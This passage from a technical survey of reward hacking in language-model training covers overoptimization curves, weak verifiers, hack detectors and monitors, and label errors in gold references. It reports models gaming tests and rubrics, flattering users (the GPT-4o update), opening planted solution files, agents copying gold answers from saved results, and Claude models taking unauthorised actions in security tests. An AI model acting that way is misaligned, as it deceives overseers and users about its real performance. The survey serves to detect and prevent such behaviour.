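In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how the gap between training reward and reference reward grows. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. This model labelled 100,000 preference pairs, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and recorded the large model's score as the "gold" reward.

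They used two kinds of optimisation: reinforcement learning, and best-of-n, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest training reward. In both, the gold reward depended on d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model:

- best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

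The constant α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly errors reduce that gain. Larger reward models had a smaller β. The table uses the best-of-n formula with α = 1 and β = 0.25 and, for simplicity, a training reward that rises linearly.

| d | Responses to choose from (n) | Training reward | Gold reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 150 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
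| 4 | 24 million | 4 | 0 | 4.00 |

The gap appears well before the gold reward peaks, and at the peak it makes up half of the apparent gain. Testing for the gap can therefore detect reward hacking earlier than waiting for the reference reward to fall.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted new results up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that skip the reward model, with GPT-4's preferences as the gold reward. Besides rising and then falling, the true reward can improve steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, according to *Optimizing the Score*.

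Gao, Schulman and Hilton also tested two common precautions. The penalty for moving too far from the starting model worked like early stopping, halting the model at an earlier point on the same curve without raising it, though they warn that this may depend on the settings. Retraining the reward model on fresh labels should raise the curve. If training has k equal stages, each with a new reward model, their formula predicts an extra gold reward of β × d × log k. Going from one stage to two therefore adds as much as going from two to four. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe later work that also found diminishing gains from retraining.

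The gold reward in these experiments is a large reward model's score. The curves show how far a small reward model departs from the large one, but they don't capture the large model's errors in predicting human preferences.

### Weak and strong verifiers

Mahmoud and colleagues made a similar comparison, with their panel of three frontier models as the reference. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer medical and science questions. Each question came with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria such as facts the answer should mention. A verifier decided which criteria the response met, and the reward was those criteria's share of the total weight. Within each subject, the runs differed only in the verifier. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both subjects.

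Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier now accepted but had rejected at the previous check. They then calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly accepted criteria that all three panel members reject / weight of all newly accepted criteria

If the verifier newly accepts criteria with weights of 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1, and the whole panel rejects the first and the last, the exploitation rate is 4/10, or 40%. The researchers treat this rate as a lower limit because a criterion doesn't count as exploited if even one panel member accepts it.

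| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak verifier, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's reward improved much less and then levelled off. Two larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise of about 25 points in medicine.

The exploitation rate can also rise because genuine successes slow down, which is less worrying. Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts ten new criteria at every check, while the number of genuine new successes falls from 15 to 5 because the model has learned most of what it can. The rate rises from 40% to 67%, although the model exploits the verifier no more than before. A developer should therefore track both counts as well as the rate.

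In this case answer quality did fall. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained with the weak verifier reached its peak score of 0.293 at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong verifier kept nearly all of its gain.

The researchers also used language models to sort 53,447 wrongly accepted criteria by type of mistake. The most common mistake, at 33%, was accepting a criterion with two requirements when the response met only one. In other cases the verifier gave credit for something the response only implied, or for addressing a related topic. The weak verifier made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of types was almost the same for both and barely changed during training. Splitting compound criteria into separate ones would be a natural first fix to test.

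### A signal that needs no panel

The panel is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal based on the trained model's own probabilities. They call it the self-internalization gap, and they measure it in three steps:

1. Show the model the rubric along with the question, and sample ten responses to each of 300 questions.
2. Calculate how probable the model finds each response with the rubric in view, and how probable it finds the same response without it.
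3. Subtract the first log-probability per token from the second, and average over all the responses.

The gap is normally negative, because the responses are more probable when the rubric is visible. If the average log-probability is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. As the model learns to satisfy the rubric without seeing it, the gap moves towards zero. When the model starts to learn tricks that raise the verifier's score instead, the gap stops closing or widens again.

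Across the four main runs, this signal correlated with the panel's reward at 0.91 to 0.97. In the medical runs with the weak verifier, the researchers compared two stopping rules on models of three sizes. Stopping where the self-internalization gap was closest to zero gave a panel reward at most 0.13% below the best, while stopping at the highest training reward gave one 0.45% to 1.81% below. Even the worse rule lost little panel reward, but the loss on HealthBench was larger.

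The signal would be unreliable if the responses written with the rubric in view also got worse during training. The panel's scores for those responses stayed high and stable in both weak-verifier runs. But the method uses the rubric as its standard, so it can't detect when the rubric itself describes a good answer poorly.

### A better rubric score for a worse answer

Mahmoud and colleagues found such a problem even with the strong verifier. When a panel of three models compared medical answers using the rubrics, it preferred the trained model to the starting model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the starting model on 78.4%. The table shows how the scores without a rubric changed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

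| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewards a response for containing something, and only 9% rewards it for avoiding errors or unwanted material. After training, the model's medical answers were 2.8 times as long and contained more incorrect claims.

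The judges were instructed to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer, which may have influenced the result. With a different prompt, they might prefer the starting model less strongly.

The exploitation rate could not reveal anything the rubric left out, because the verifier and the panel used the same rubric. A developer who trains on rubrics therefore needs two comparisons, one with a better verifier that uses the same rubric and one with a judge that doesn't see the rubric.

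### Locating the start of hacking

In ordinary training nobody knows exactly when hacking began, so it is hard to tell whether a detector is early or late. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by planting the fault. They added a bonus to an ordinary judge's score whenever a response had a chosen feature:

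training reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus (0 or 1)

The ordinary judge's score serves as the reference reward, so the average gap is half the share of responses that earn the bonus. The researchers defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which both the gap and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature crossed set thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common onset step.

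Hacking appeared in six of eight runs. It started earlier when the feature tended to occur in good answers during the first 60 steps, probably because training then reinforced the feature along with the good answers. Self-praise tended to occur in worse answers and took more than 450 steps to appear.

They then gave detectors the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores from the training logs, but not the bonus. Their own detector is a language-model agent that compares early and late responses, forms a theory about the shortcut and searches for the step where it began. The fixed monitor in the table examines the logs step by step.

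| Feature that earned the bonus | Onset | Agent's estimate | Fixed monitor's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases, medical questions | 68 | 75 | missed |
| Certain words, medical questions | 91 | 86 | missed |
| Certain words, instruction following | 116 | 132 | 169 |
| A set format, instruction following | 301 | 383 | 283 |
| Self-praise, medical questions | 460 | 454 | missed |
| Self-praise, instruction following | 478 | 482 | 332 |

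The agent dated the start of hacking to within 16 steps in five of the six runs. It was 82 steps late in the sixth, but hacking grew so gradually in that run that the 12 pairs of thresholds put its start anywhere from step 301 to step 443. The agent could compare a suspicious step with later ones, which a live monitor couldn't do. All six runs contained hacking, so they don't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without hacking.

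Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, try to predict the onset of reward hacking before training begins. They define onset as the first training step at which at least half of the model's attempts are hacks, which is much later than the first sign of a gap. They trained their models on programming problems in environments with a known loophole, such as being able to write the test that grades their code.

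SimHack is a small simulator that tracks, for each problem, the probability that an attempt will be correct, a hack or neither. At each simulated step, it draws some attempts at random, then updates the probabilities for all the problems using patterns learned from real training runs. Deng and colleagues fitted it to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict eight kinds of training run for a model with four billion.

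The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. Using five real runs of the same kind to predict another five gave an error of 23.5%, because the onset varies a lot by chance. The hacking rate before training predicted the onset poorly, since some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach 50%.

The researchers also used the simulator to choose four orders for the training problems, which delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders. Putting easy problems first made hacking start earlier, perhaps because correct solutions to the later, harder problems were too rare to compete with hacks. The method needs earlier runs on the same problems and a detector that already recognises the hack, so it can't predict a kind of hack that nobody has seen.

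### Reading transcripts and planting loopholes

A language model can also check individual transcripts for hacks. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, combined 11 public datasets into a benchmark of 92,761 entries and tested six inexpensive models on 5,021 of the responses. The models' AUROC scores were between 0.817 and 0.962. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen hack a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean response, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

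The false alarm rates differed more, from 2.2% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 35.3% for GPT-5 Nano. If hacks and clean responses were equally common in the test, Gemini's results imply that it caught about 89% of hacks. In a training run where 1% of responses are hacks, only about 29% of the responses it flags would be hacks. The flagged share is still useful for following a trend, because it would rise from about 3% to about 11% as the share of hacks rose from 1% to 10%.

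Accuracy on long tasks was lower than the average scores suggest. Two datasets involve using tools over many turns, and four of the five models tested on them were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate there than on the rest. Training a detector on other datasets didn't reliably help with a new one. It raised the AUROC on five of six held-out datasets but lowered it by 0.14 on the sixth.

Developers who plant a loophole themselves can detect its use without a judge. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) added a simulated file system to text games such as Wordle. Some games had a hidden file with the solution, others had a bug in the visible source code, and two-player games exposed the opponent's instructions. A program recorded whether the model read the file or exploited the bug.

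Twelve models used a planted hack in 17.2% of trials on average, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Most hacked more often as the games got harder. Explicitly forbidding hacks reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it. When models played ten Wordle games in a row and could remember the earlier ones, a model that had hacked once almost always hacked again.

The program keeps an exact record, but it counts opening the solution file as a hack even if the model was only exploring and never used the answer. Hacking rates varied widely between loopholes. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but exploited the bug in 28% of trials, so a model that doesn't exploit one planted loophole may still exploit another.

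### Letting a detector change the reward

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use a detector to reduce the reward for suspicious responses during training. They first train two models, the Hacker and the Auditor, against each other. The Hacker is a language model that learns to get high scores from a fixed reward model while avoiding detection by the Auditor. The Auditor is a small classifier that uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability A that a response is genuine.

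The Auditor learns from two sets of examples. The genuine ones are responses that people preferred. The exploits are Hacker responses that score higher than the preferred response but differ from the rejected one in an unusual way, judging by the activations. The researchers then freeze the Auditor and train a new model on

adjusted reward = training reward × A^γ

where γ sets how severe the reduction is. With γ = 2, a response with a training reward of 0.9 keeps 0.71 if A is 0.89 but only 0.04 if A is 0.21.

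Those values of A are averages for genuine responses and exploits in a test where both had high training rewards. The training rewards averaged 0.91 for genuine responses and 0.89 for exploits, so no cutoff on the training reward could have separated the two groups. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| | Before training | Ordinary training | Retrained reward model | With the Auditor |
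|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic answers | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length (tokens) | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Code that games its tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The retrained reward model learned from the same Hacker's responses, so the difference between the last two columns is due to the Auditor. The model trained with the Auditor also solved slightly more programming problems than the one with ordinary training (38.4% vs. 37.1%).

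The Auditor can be exploited, like any reference used in training. Beigi and colleagues expect a frozen Auditor to resist this because it has trained against a Hacker that was trying to evade it. But the model still gamed tests almost five times as often after training as before, so a developer who uses this method needs another reference that stays out of training. An Auditor trained on sycophancy also works fairly well on excessive length, with an AUROC of at least 0.75, but transfer to or from code gaming gives only 0.55 to 0.62.

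*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that signs of reward hacking often appear in a model's activations before they appear in its final output. A monitor could use these signs to interrupt a response, but they don't necessarily appear earlier in training.

### The sycophantic update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

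The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

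An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 6 and a flattering one 5, while users rate them 5 and 9. The frank answer scores higher on the primary signal alone, but if users' ratings make up 30% of the reward, it gets 5.7 and the flattering one gets 6.2. Training then favours flattery even though the primary signal hasn't changed.

Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the positive results and later called that the wrong decision.

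The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Comparing the new reward signal with the user trial would not have revealed the problem. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used in training, so users' liking for flattery would skew both the reward signal and the trial results.

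The gap between users' ratings and the primary signal would have been more informative. In the invented example, this gap is −1 for the frank answer and +4 for the flattering one, so the average gap would rise as flattery became more common. OpenAI hasn't published these figures, so we can't tell how large the rise was or whether it would have been noticeable.

The most direct check would have used gold items where the agreeable answer is wrong, such as conversations in which a user is confident about a false claim or excited about a reckless plan. Experts would have decided in advance how much a good answer should agree with the user. An average over all conversations could easily hide the change in flattery, because most questions give the model little opportunity to flatter.

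The expert testers were also a reference, and they disagreed with the user ratings. But OpenAI had no threshold for acting on their unease. It has since said it will block a release over behavioural problems even when the evidence is only qualitative and the user trials look good.

### After an alarm

The developer should first use an anchor set to rule out drift in the training judge and the reference. If neither has drifted, the developer can read the current outputs with the largest residuals to find out what the model is exploiting.

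Stopping the run is the simplest response, but when to stop depends on the signal used. The table shows when each signal reached its best value in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the smallest model and the weak verifier.

| Signal | Best value at step |
|---|---|
| HealthBench | 200 |
| Panel's reward | 250 |
| Self-internalization gap | 250 |
| Training reward | 450 or later, in a run of 475 |

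The training reward gave no useful warning. The other signals identify a peak only after it has passed, because a single lower score may be due to chance. *EvalStop* (2026) proposes stopping after a set number of consecutive declines in an outside evaluation and keeping the best saved version of the model. In its simulations, this rule stopped 1.5% of healthy runs early. If the evaluation runs every 25 steps and the limit is three declines, a run that peaks at step 250 would stop at step 325 at the earliest. The extra 75 steps waste computing but don't affect the saved model.

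Rolling back to the version with the highest reference reward doesn't remove all the hacking. In the best-of-n example, half of the apparent gain at the peak was false, and in the medical run the panel rejected 39% of the newly accepted criteria even at the first check. If the hack is harmful in itself, such as tampering with tests, the developer may have to go back to a version from before the hack appeared, or start again.

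The model will probably learn the same hack again unless the developer also changes the reward. If the judge is flawed, the developer can use a stronger one or retrain the reward model on examples of the hack. If the rubric is flawed, they can add criteria for what the answers now get wrong. Subtracting points whenever a monitor detects a hack is riskier because, as Deng and colleagues warn, the model may learn to hide the behaviour from the monitor. The developer needs a new baseline for the gap after any of these changes, since the old and new training rewards are on different scales.

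When the fault is in the environment, the developer can close the loophole or drop the task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) followed several incidents in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic later said that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and it was working to fix or remove training environments that encourage such behaviour. According to *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a forum post, the company also paused its highest-risk reinforcement learning.

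Anthropic has added a deliberately misconfigured security task to its pre-release tests. A model can succeed at the task only by going beyond the permitted limits, so the correct score is zero for every model. Anthropic can therefore measure the residual exactly without a panel.

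## How errors in the reference distort the test

Few references are as dependable as a test task on which the correct score is zero for every model. Most consist of labels, and some of the labels are wrong. Suppose a rater and a reference each choose between two labels and make mistakes independently. If the rater is right with probability a and the reference with probability b, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

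agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

When the reference is right on 90% of items (b = 90%), a perfect rater agrees with it on only 90%. A rater who is also right 90% of the time agrees with it on 82%, because both are right on 81% of items and both are wrong on 1%.

If the mistakes aren't independent, the share of items that both get wrong, m, can be anything the two accuracies allow. The general formula is

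agreement = a + b − 1 + 2m

Among equally accurate raters, each percentage point of mistakes shared with the reference therefore adds two points of agreement with it. The table uses a reference that is right 90% of the time.

| Rater | True accuracy | Agreement with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100% | 90% |
| Makes independent mistakes | 90% | 82% |
| Makes exactly the reference's mistakes | 90% | 100% |
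| Makes the reference's mistakes and some others | 85% | 95% |

A developer who ranked these raters by agreement with the gold labels would prefer one who is wrong on 15% of items to one who is never wrong. This ranking most penalizes raters who know more than whoever wrote the labels.

The errors also make the test with 69 gold items flag too many good raters. The test flags anyone who matches 57 or fewer of the reference's labels. With a perfect reference, it flags 4% of raters who are right 90% of the time. With this reference, the same raters match only about 57 labels on average, and the test flags about 60% of them. The developer can lower the threshold, but the test then needs about 157 items instead of 69 to distinguish a rater who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 80% of the time, and a rater who copies the reference's mistakes still passes.

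Reference errors often cluster in one topic. If half of 20 legal gold labels are wrong, a lawyer who answers all 20 correctly matches ten of them, the same as someone who guesses. Splitting the results by topic helps find raters who are weak in one subject, but in this case it would wrongly identify the lawyer as one of them.

When mistakes are independent, agreement with the reference understates the accuracy of any rater who does better than a coin flip. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves a related result, that a model's accuracy against combined human labels can be a lower bound on its true accuracy. Shared mistakes can push agreement above true accuracy, as the table shows.

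People who check a model's answers may also err more in one direction than the other. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a formula for this case. If the checkers accept a share s of correct answers and a share f of wrong ones, a model with true accuracy θ gets a measured accuracy of

r = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Suppose s is 95% and f is 10%. A model that is right 20% of the time then scores 27%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 86.5%. The errors raise the weak model's score and lower the strong one's, so a gap of 70 points shrinks to 59.5. Collecting more labels doesn't help. With 10,000 answers, chance moves the result by less than a point, but the strong model still scores close to 86.5%.

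A developer who knows s and f can solve the formula for the true accuracy:

θ = (r − f) / (s − f)

This turns 86.5% back into 90%. The formula assumes that error rates are the same for every model, which is false if one model's wrong answers are more persuasive than another's.

### How gold labels go wrong

Gold labels can be wrong even when the experts did their work well. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running systems, mostly for contract review, in which one language model rewrites another's instructions to raise the second model's score. Human reviewers had recorded whether each clause broke the rules and explained why in a comment. A program then converted their records into gold labels by searching the metadata for a particular string. When the string was missing, the program labelled the clause acceptable, even if the reviewer's comment described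 a violation.

One agreement lacked tax clauses that its jurisdiction required, but its gold label was "compliant". The agent correctly reported the omission, and the judge marked its answer wrong. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at the job. Comparing each label with the reviewer's comment could have revealed the error without more expert work.

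Another faulty label helped reveal that some agents had seen the gold answers. In a set of 47 contract cases, one gold answer required the agent to report a full stop in a standard preamble as a fatal violation. No honest reading of the contract leads to that answer, so an honest agent can pass at most 46 cases. In some runs, agents passed all 47. They had access to files and had found saved results containing the gold answers. Without tools or saved files, the same agent passed 68.1% of the cases.

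Those runs are an extreme example of copying the reference's mistakes. Wahi now plants impossible cases and treats a perfect score as a reason to investigate. One such case is enough if its gold answer is bizarre. When raters choose between two labels, the developer needs several, because an honest rater with 90% accuracy matches a deliberately wrong label one time in ten. That rater would match five out of five once in 100,000 tests. The developer also has to leave these items out when calculating accuracy.

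Even with correct gold labels, the comparison can be faulty. Wahi's system accepted a quoted passage only if at least half of all the different words in the quoted and gold passages appeared in both. If the gold passage has 40 different words and the agent quotes only the 18 that matter, the overlap is 45% and the agent fails.

In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced a judge's scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, so the software silently filled in a score of 3 out of 5 every time. The average distance from the reference scores fell from 0.96 to 0.92, because a constant 3 was closer to the typical reference score than the working judge's 4s and 5s were. The system therefore selected the broken judge. Checking the correlation with the reference would also have revealed the problem, since a constant score contains no information about quality.

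### Auditing an answer key

Auditors often look for wrong labels among the questions that many models fail. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, did this for eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions. They ran ten models and flagged a question when at least half of the models with readable answers chose the same answer and it differed from the key. GPT-5.4 then checked 998 of the 1,140 flagged questions against a restricted list of official sources.

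| Finding | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The key is wrong | 238 | 23.8% |
| The key is right after all | 653 | 65.4% |
| The key and the models are both wrong | 16 | 1.6% |
| Uncertain | 91 | 9.1% |

One confirmed error concerns the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. The correct answer is 52 bytes, but the key has 60. Replacing the key with the models' preferred answer on every checked question would have fixed this error and 237 others but introduced 653 new ones. Models often agree on a wrong answer, so their agreement justifies checking a label but not changing it.

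The 23.8% applies only to the flagged questions. The confirmed errors amount to about 0.5% of all questions, but nobody checked the unflagged ones, where the models and the key may share a mistake. The flags were also unevenly spread, with 795 in a single benchmark.

Two people reviewed 50 of GPT-5.4's verdicts and, after settling their differences, confirmed 46. The remaining uncertainty is partly about what counts as an error. For one software vulnerability, the US National Vulnerability Database listed two official severity assessments. The key matched one, and GPT-5.4 chose the other. GPT-5.4 was also one of the ten models whose answers raised the flags, so its verdicts may repeat some of their mistakes.

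Some low scores have causes unrelated to the answer key. GPT-5.4 scored 0.3% on one benchmark because the benchmark's settings limited answers to five tokens, which was below the service's minimum. Every request failed, and the scoring program read stray letters in the error messages as answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, the model scored 81.4%. Reading a few raw outputs would have revealed the problem.

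### Why hard items have more wrong labels

Gold items need to be as hard as the real work, so a developer may collect the items that most raters or models get wrong. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured how this affects label quality, using the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. According to the newer of two human relabellings of these images, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong.

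Guo then selected the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Among those with a clear new label, 61% had a wrong original label. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. Such a selection is meant to find images of a single, correctly labelled object that classifiers still get wrong, but only 11% were of this kind.

A typical classifier in the study was marked wrong on about half of the wrongly labelled images, and correctly labelled images were rarely misclassified by all 66. Guo's figures imply that about a fifth of the wrongly labelled images passed this filter, compared with fewer than 2% of the correctly labelled ones. Each time a stricter filter halved the number of selected images, the share with wrong labels grew by a factor of about 1.4.

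ImageNet-Hard is a benchmark built from images that a model failed to recognise. Of the images it took from ImageNet, 32% have no correct label among the accepted answers. When Guo rescored the best model on the images that contain something from ImageNet's list of objects, its accuracy rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, even though many individual verdicts changed. The model gained credit for 26% of its original errors. It lost credit for 13% of its original successes, because it had matched a label for an object that wasn't in the image.

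The ranking of models also changed little, and none of the top ten moved more than two places. A reference with many errors can therefore be good enough to compare models but a poor basis for training on individual labels or dismissing a rater.

People can remove much of the problem by checking hard items before using them. For ImageNet-A, another benchmark of difficult images, people selected clear images of single objects after the models had failed on them. One annotator checked a sample of 200 images and found wrong labels on 10%, about the same as in ImageNet as a whole, but couldn't decide on 60 of the images. The ImageNet relabellings are also imperfect references. They agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images, and according to the older one, 69% of the 1,892 hardest images have wrong labels.

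### Why a verifier's signal depends on J

A verifier also makes two kinds of error. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of right answers it rejects. J is one minus the sum of the two rates. The first three rows of the table use rates from Gupta and Joshi.

| Verifier | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500, a mathematics test | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
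| Language-model verifier on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B, a reward model, on a calibration set | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 0 |

Accuracy can be misleading. If 90% of a model's answers are wrong, a verifier that rejects everything is 90% accurate, but its J is zero. Error rates measured on one subject may not apply to another. Rule-based checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers in mathematics, but 42% to 65% in general science.

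J matters because training typically compares several of the model's responses to the same prompt and makes a response more likely if its reward is above the group's average. Suppose a verifier gives a reward of 1 for each answer it accepts, and has a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%. A right answer gets 0.8 on average and a wrong one gets 0.1. The difference, 0.7, is J. Subtracting the group's average removes anything that right and wrong answers have in common, so only this difference helps the model learn.

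When both error rates are 1 − b, J is 2b − 1. In the agreement formula, agreement also rises by 2b − 1 points for each point of a rater's accuracy. With a reference accuracy of 90%, both the learning signal and the differences between raters therefore shrink to 80% of their true size.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation for the whole of training. If p is the share of a model's responses that are wrong, then

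rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The sign of J decides the direction. If J is positive, wrong answers die out, and if J is negative, they take over. The prediction held when the researchers trained a small Qwen model on programming tasks, where accuracy rose for positive J and fell for negative J.

The equation assumes that the verifier has one error rate for all right answers and one for all wrong answers. It also assumes that the model gets some answers right from the start, because otherwise training has nothing to reinforce.

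A model can learn at different speeds from two verifiers with the same J. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment at J = 0.3 in which a model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. The equation gives one possible reason. Suppose 80% of the responses are wrong and the two error rates are 20% and 50%. If the 50% rate is for false positives, J/σ is 0.60. If it is for false negatives, the rewards vary less and J/σ is 0.68. The order reverses once most responses are right, so false positives should slow learning more than false negatives do on tasks that a model usually fails.

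### When noise slows training and when it misdirects it

In the theory of Rad and colleagues, a noisy verifier with a positive J delays learning, but the model eventually becomes as accurate as with clean rewards. That explains why some models tolerate wrong rewards on 40% of questions. In practice, developers have a limited budget, so a long enough delay leaves the model less accurate when training ends. Training also usually penalizes the model for moving too far from its starting point. It then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and because that point depends on J, longer training doesn't close the gap with clean rewards. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, random errors lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, depending mainly on the model.

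As with raters, noise misdirects training when it favours particular wrong answers that the model also gives. If the key for the packet question has 60 instead of 52, every right answer earns 0 and every answer of 60 earns 1. If 30% of the model's wrong answers are 60, then J for this question is 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, and training makes the mistake more common. If the model never answers 60, every response earns 0 and the question has no effect. A verifier can therefore have a high average J but a negative J on some questions.

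Two experiments in Gupta and Joshi's survey fit this account. In one, researchers used the model's own most common answer to each question as the key. Only 37% of these keys were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong answers didn't match the wrong key. In the other, researchers replaced correct keys with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. Accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points on average when they replaced 10% of the keys, and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them. (Even this experiment suffered from faulty references, since 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers turned out to be right.)

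Weak software tests seem to be less harmful, as long as the model doesn't learn to exploit them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families on programming tasks whose tests accept some faulty programs. Gupta and Joshi report that the weak tests raised the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. The share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow in any of the three families. Still, close to half of the seemingly undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. The rest went to correct programs that a stricter set of tests rejected, so the stricter tests were an imperfect reference too.

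Those bugs were concentrated in tasks that the researcher could identify from a small sample of programs before training. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half the false positives.

Test scores can improve after training even when the verifier is uninformative. In another study in the survey, random rewards, which have a J of zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Models from other families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen many of the problems. A developer can guard against this by also training with random rewards and by testing on problems newer than the model.

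### Correcting for a verifier's errors

If the error rates are known, developers can adjust the rewards. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do it. The *backward correction* replaces each reward with

(reward − false positive rate) / J

which is the formula for recovering true accuracy, applied to a single verdict. The *forward correction* doesn't estimate the true reward. It multiplies each response's push on the model by the false negative rate if the verifier accepted the response, and by the false negative rate minus 1 if the verifier rejected it. The table uses a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%.

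| | Ordinary reward | Backward | Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 1 | 1.29 | 0.2 |
| Verifier rejects | 0 | −0.14 | −0.8 |
| Average for a right answer | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Average for a wrong answer | 0.1 | 0 | −0.7 |

The backward correction makes the average rewards equal the true rewards. The forward correction gives right answers no push on average and makes wrong ones less likely, which leaves more probability for the right ones. It needs only the false negative rate, while the backward correction also needs the false positive rate and becomes unstable when J is small, because it divides by J. At J = 0.1, the rewards for acceptance and rejection are ten points apart, so each mistaken verdict has a large effect.

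Both corrections have to replace the usual normalisation, which subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the spread. Each correction only rescales the rewards and adds a constant, so normalisation would make all three columns identical. Cai and colleagues therefore pass the corrected values directly to the training step.

This makes it harder to tell why the corrections help. In all three columns, right answers earn more than wrong ones on average, so the ordinary reward already points in the right direction if the error rates are constant. Some of the benefit may come from dropping the normalisation. Consistent with this, the forward correction's results hardly changed when the researchers gave it false negative rates between 10% and 30% instead of the true 20%. A run without normalisation or correction would help separate the two explanations.

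In practice the false negative rate is unknown, so Cai and colleagues estimate it during training with an appeals procedure:

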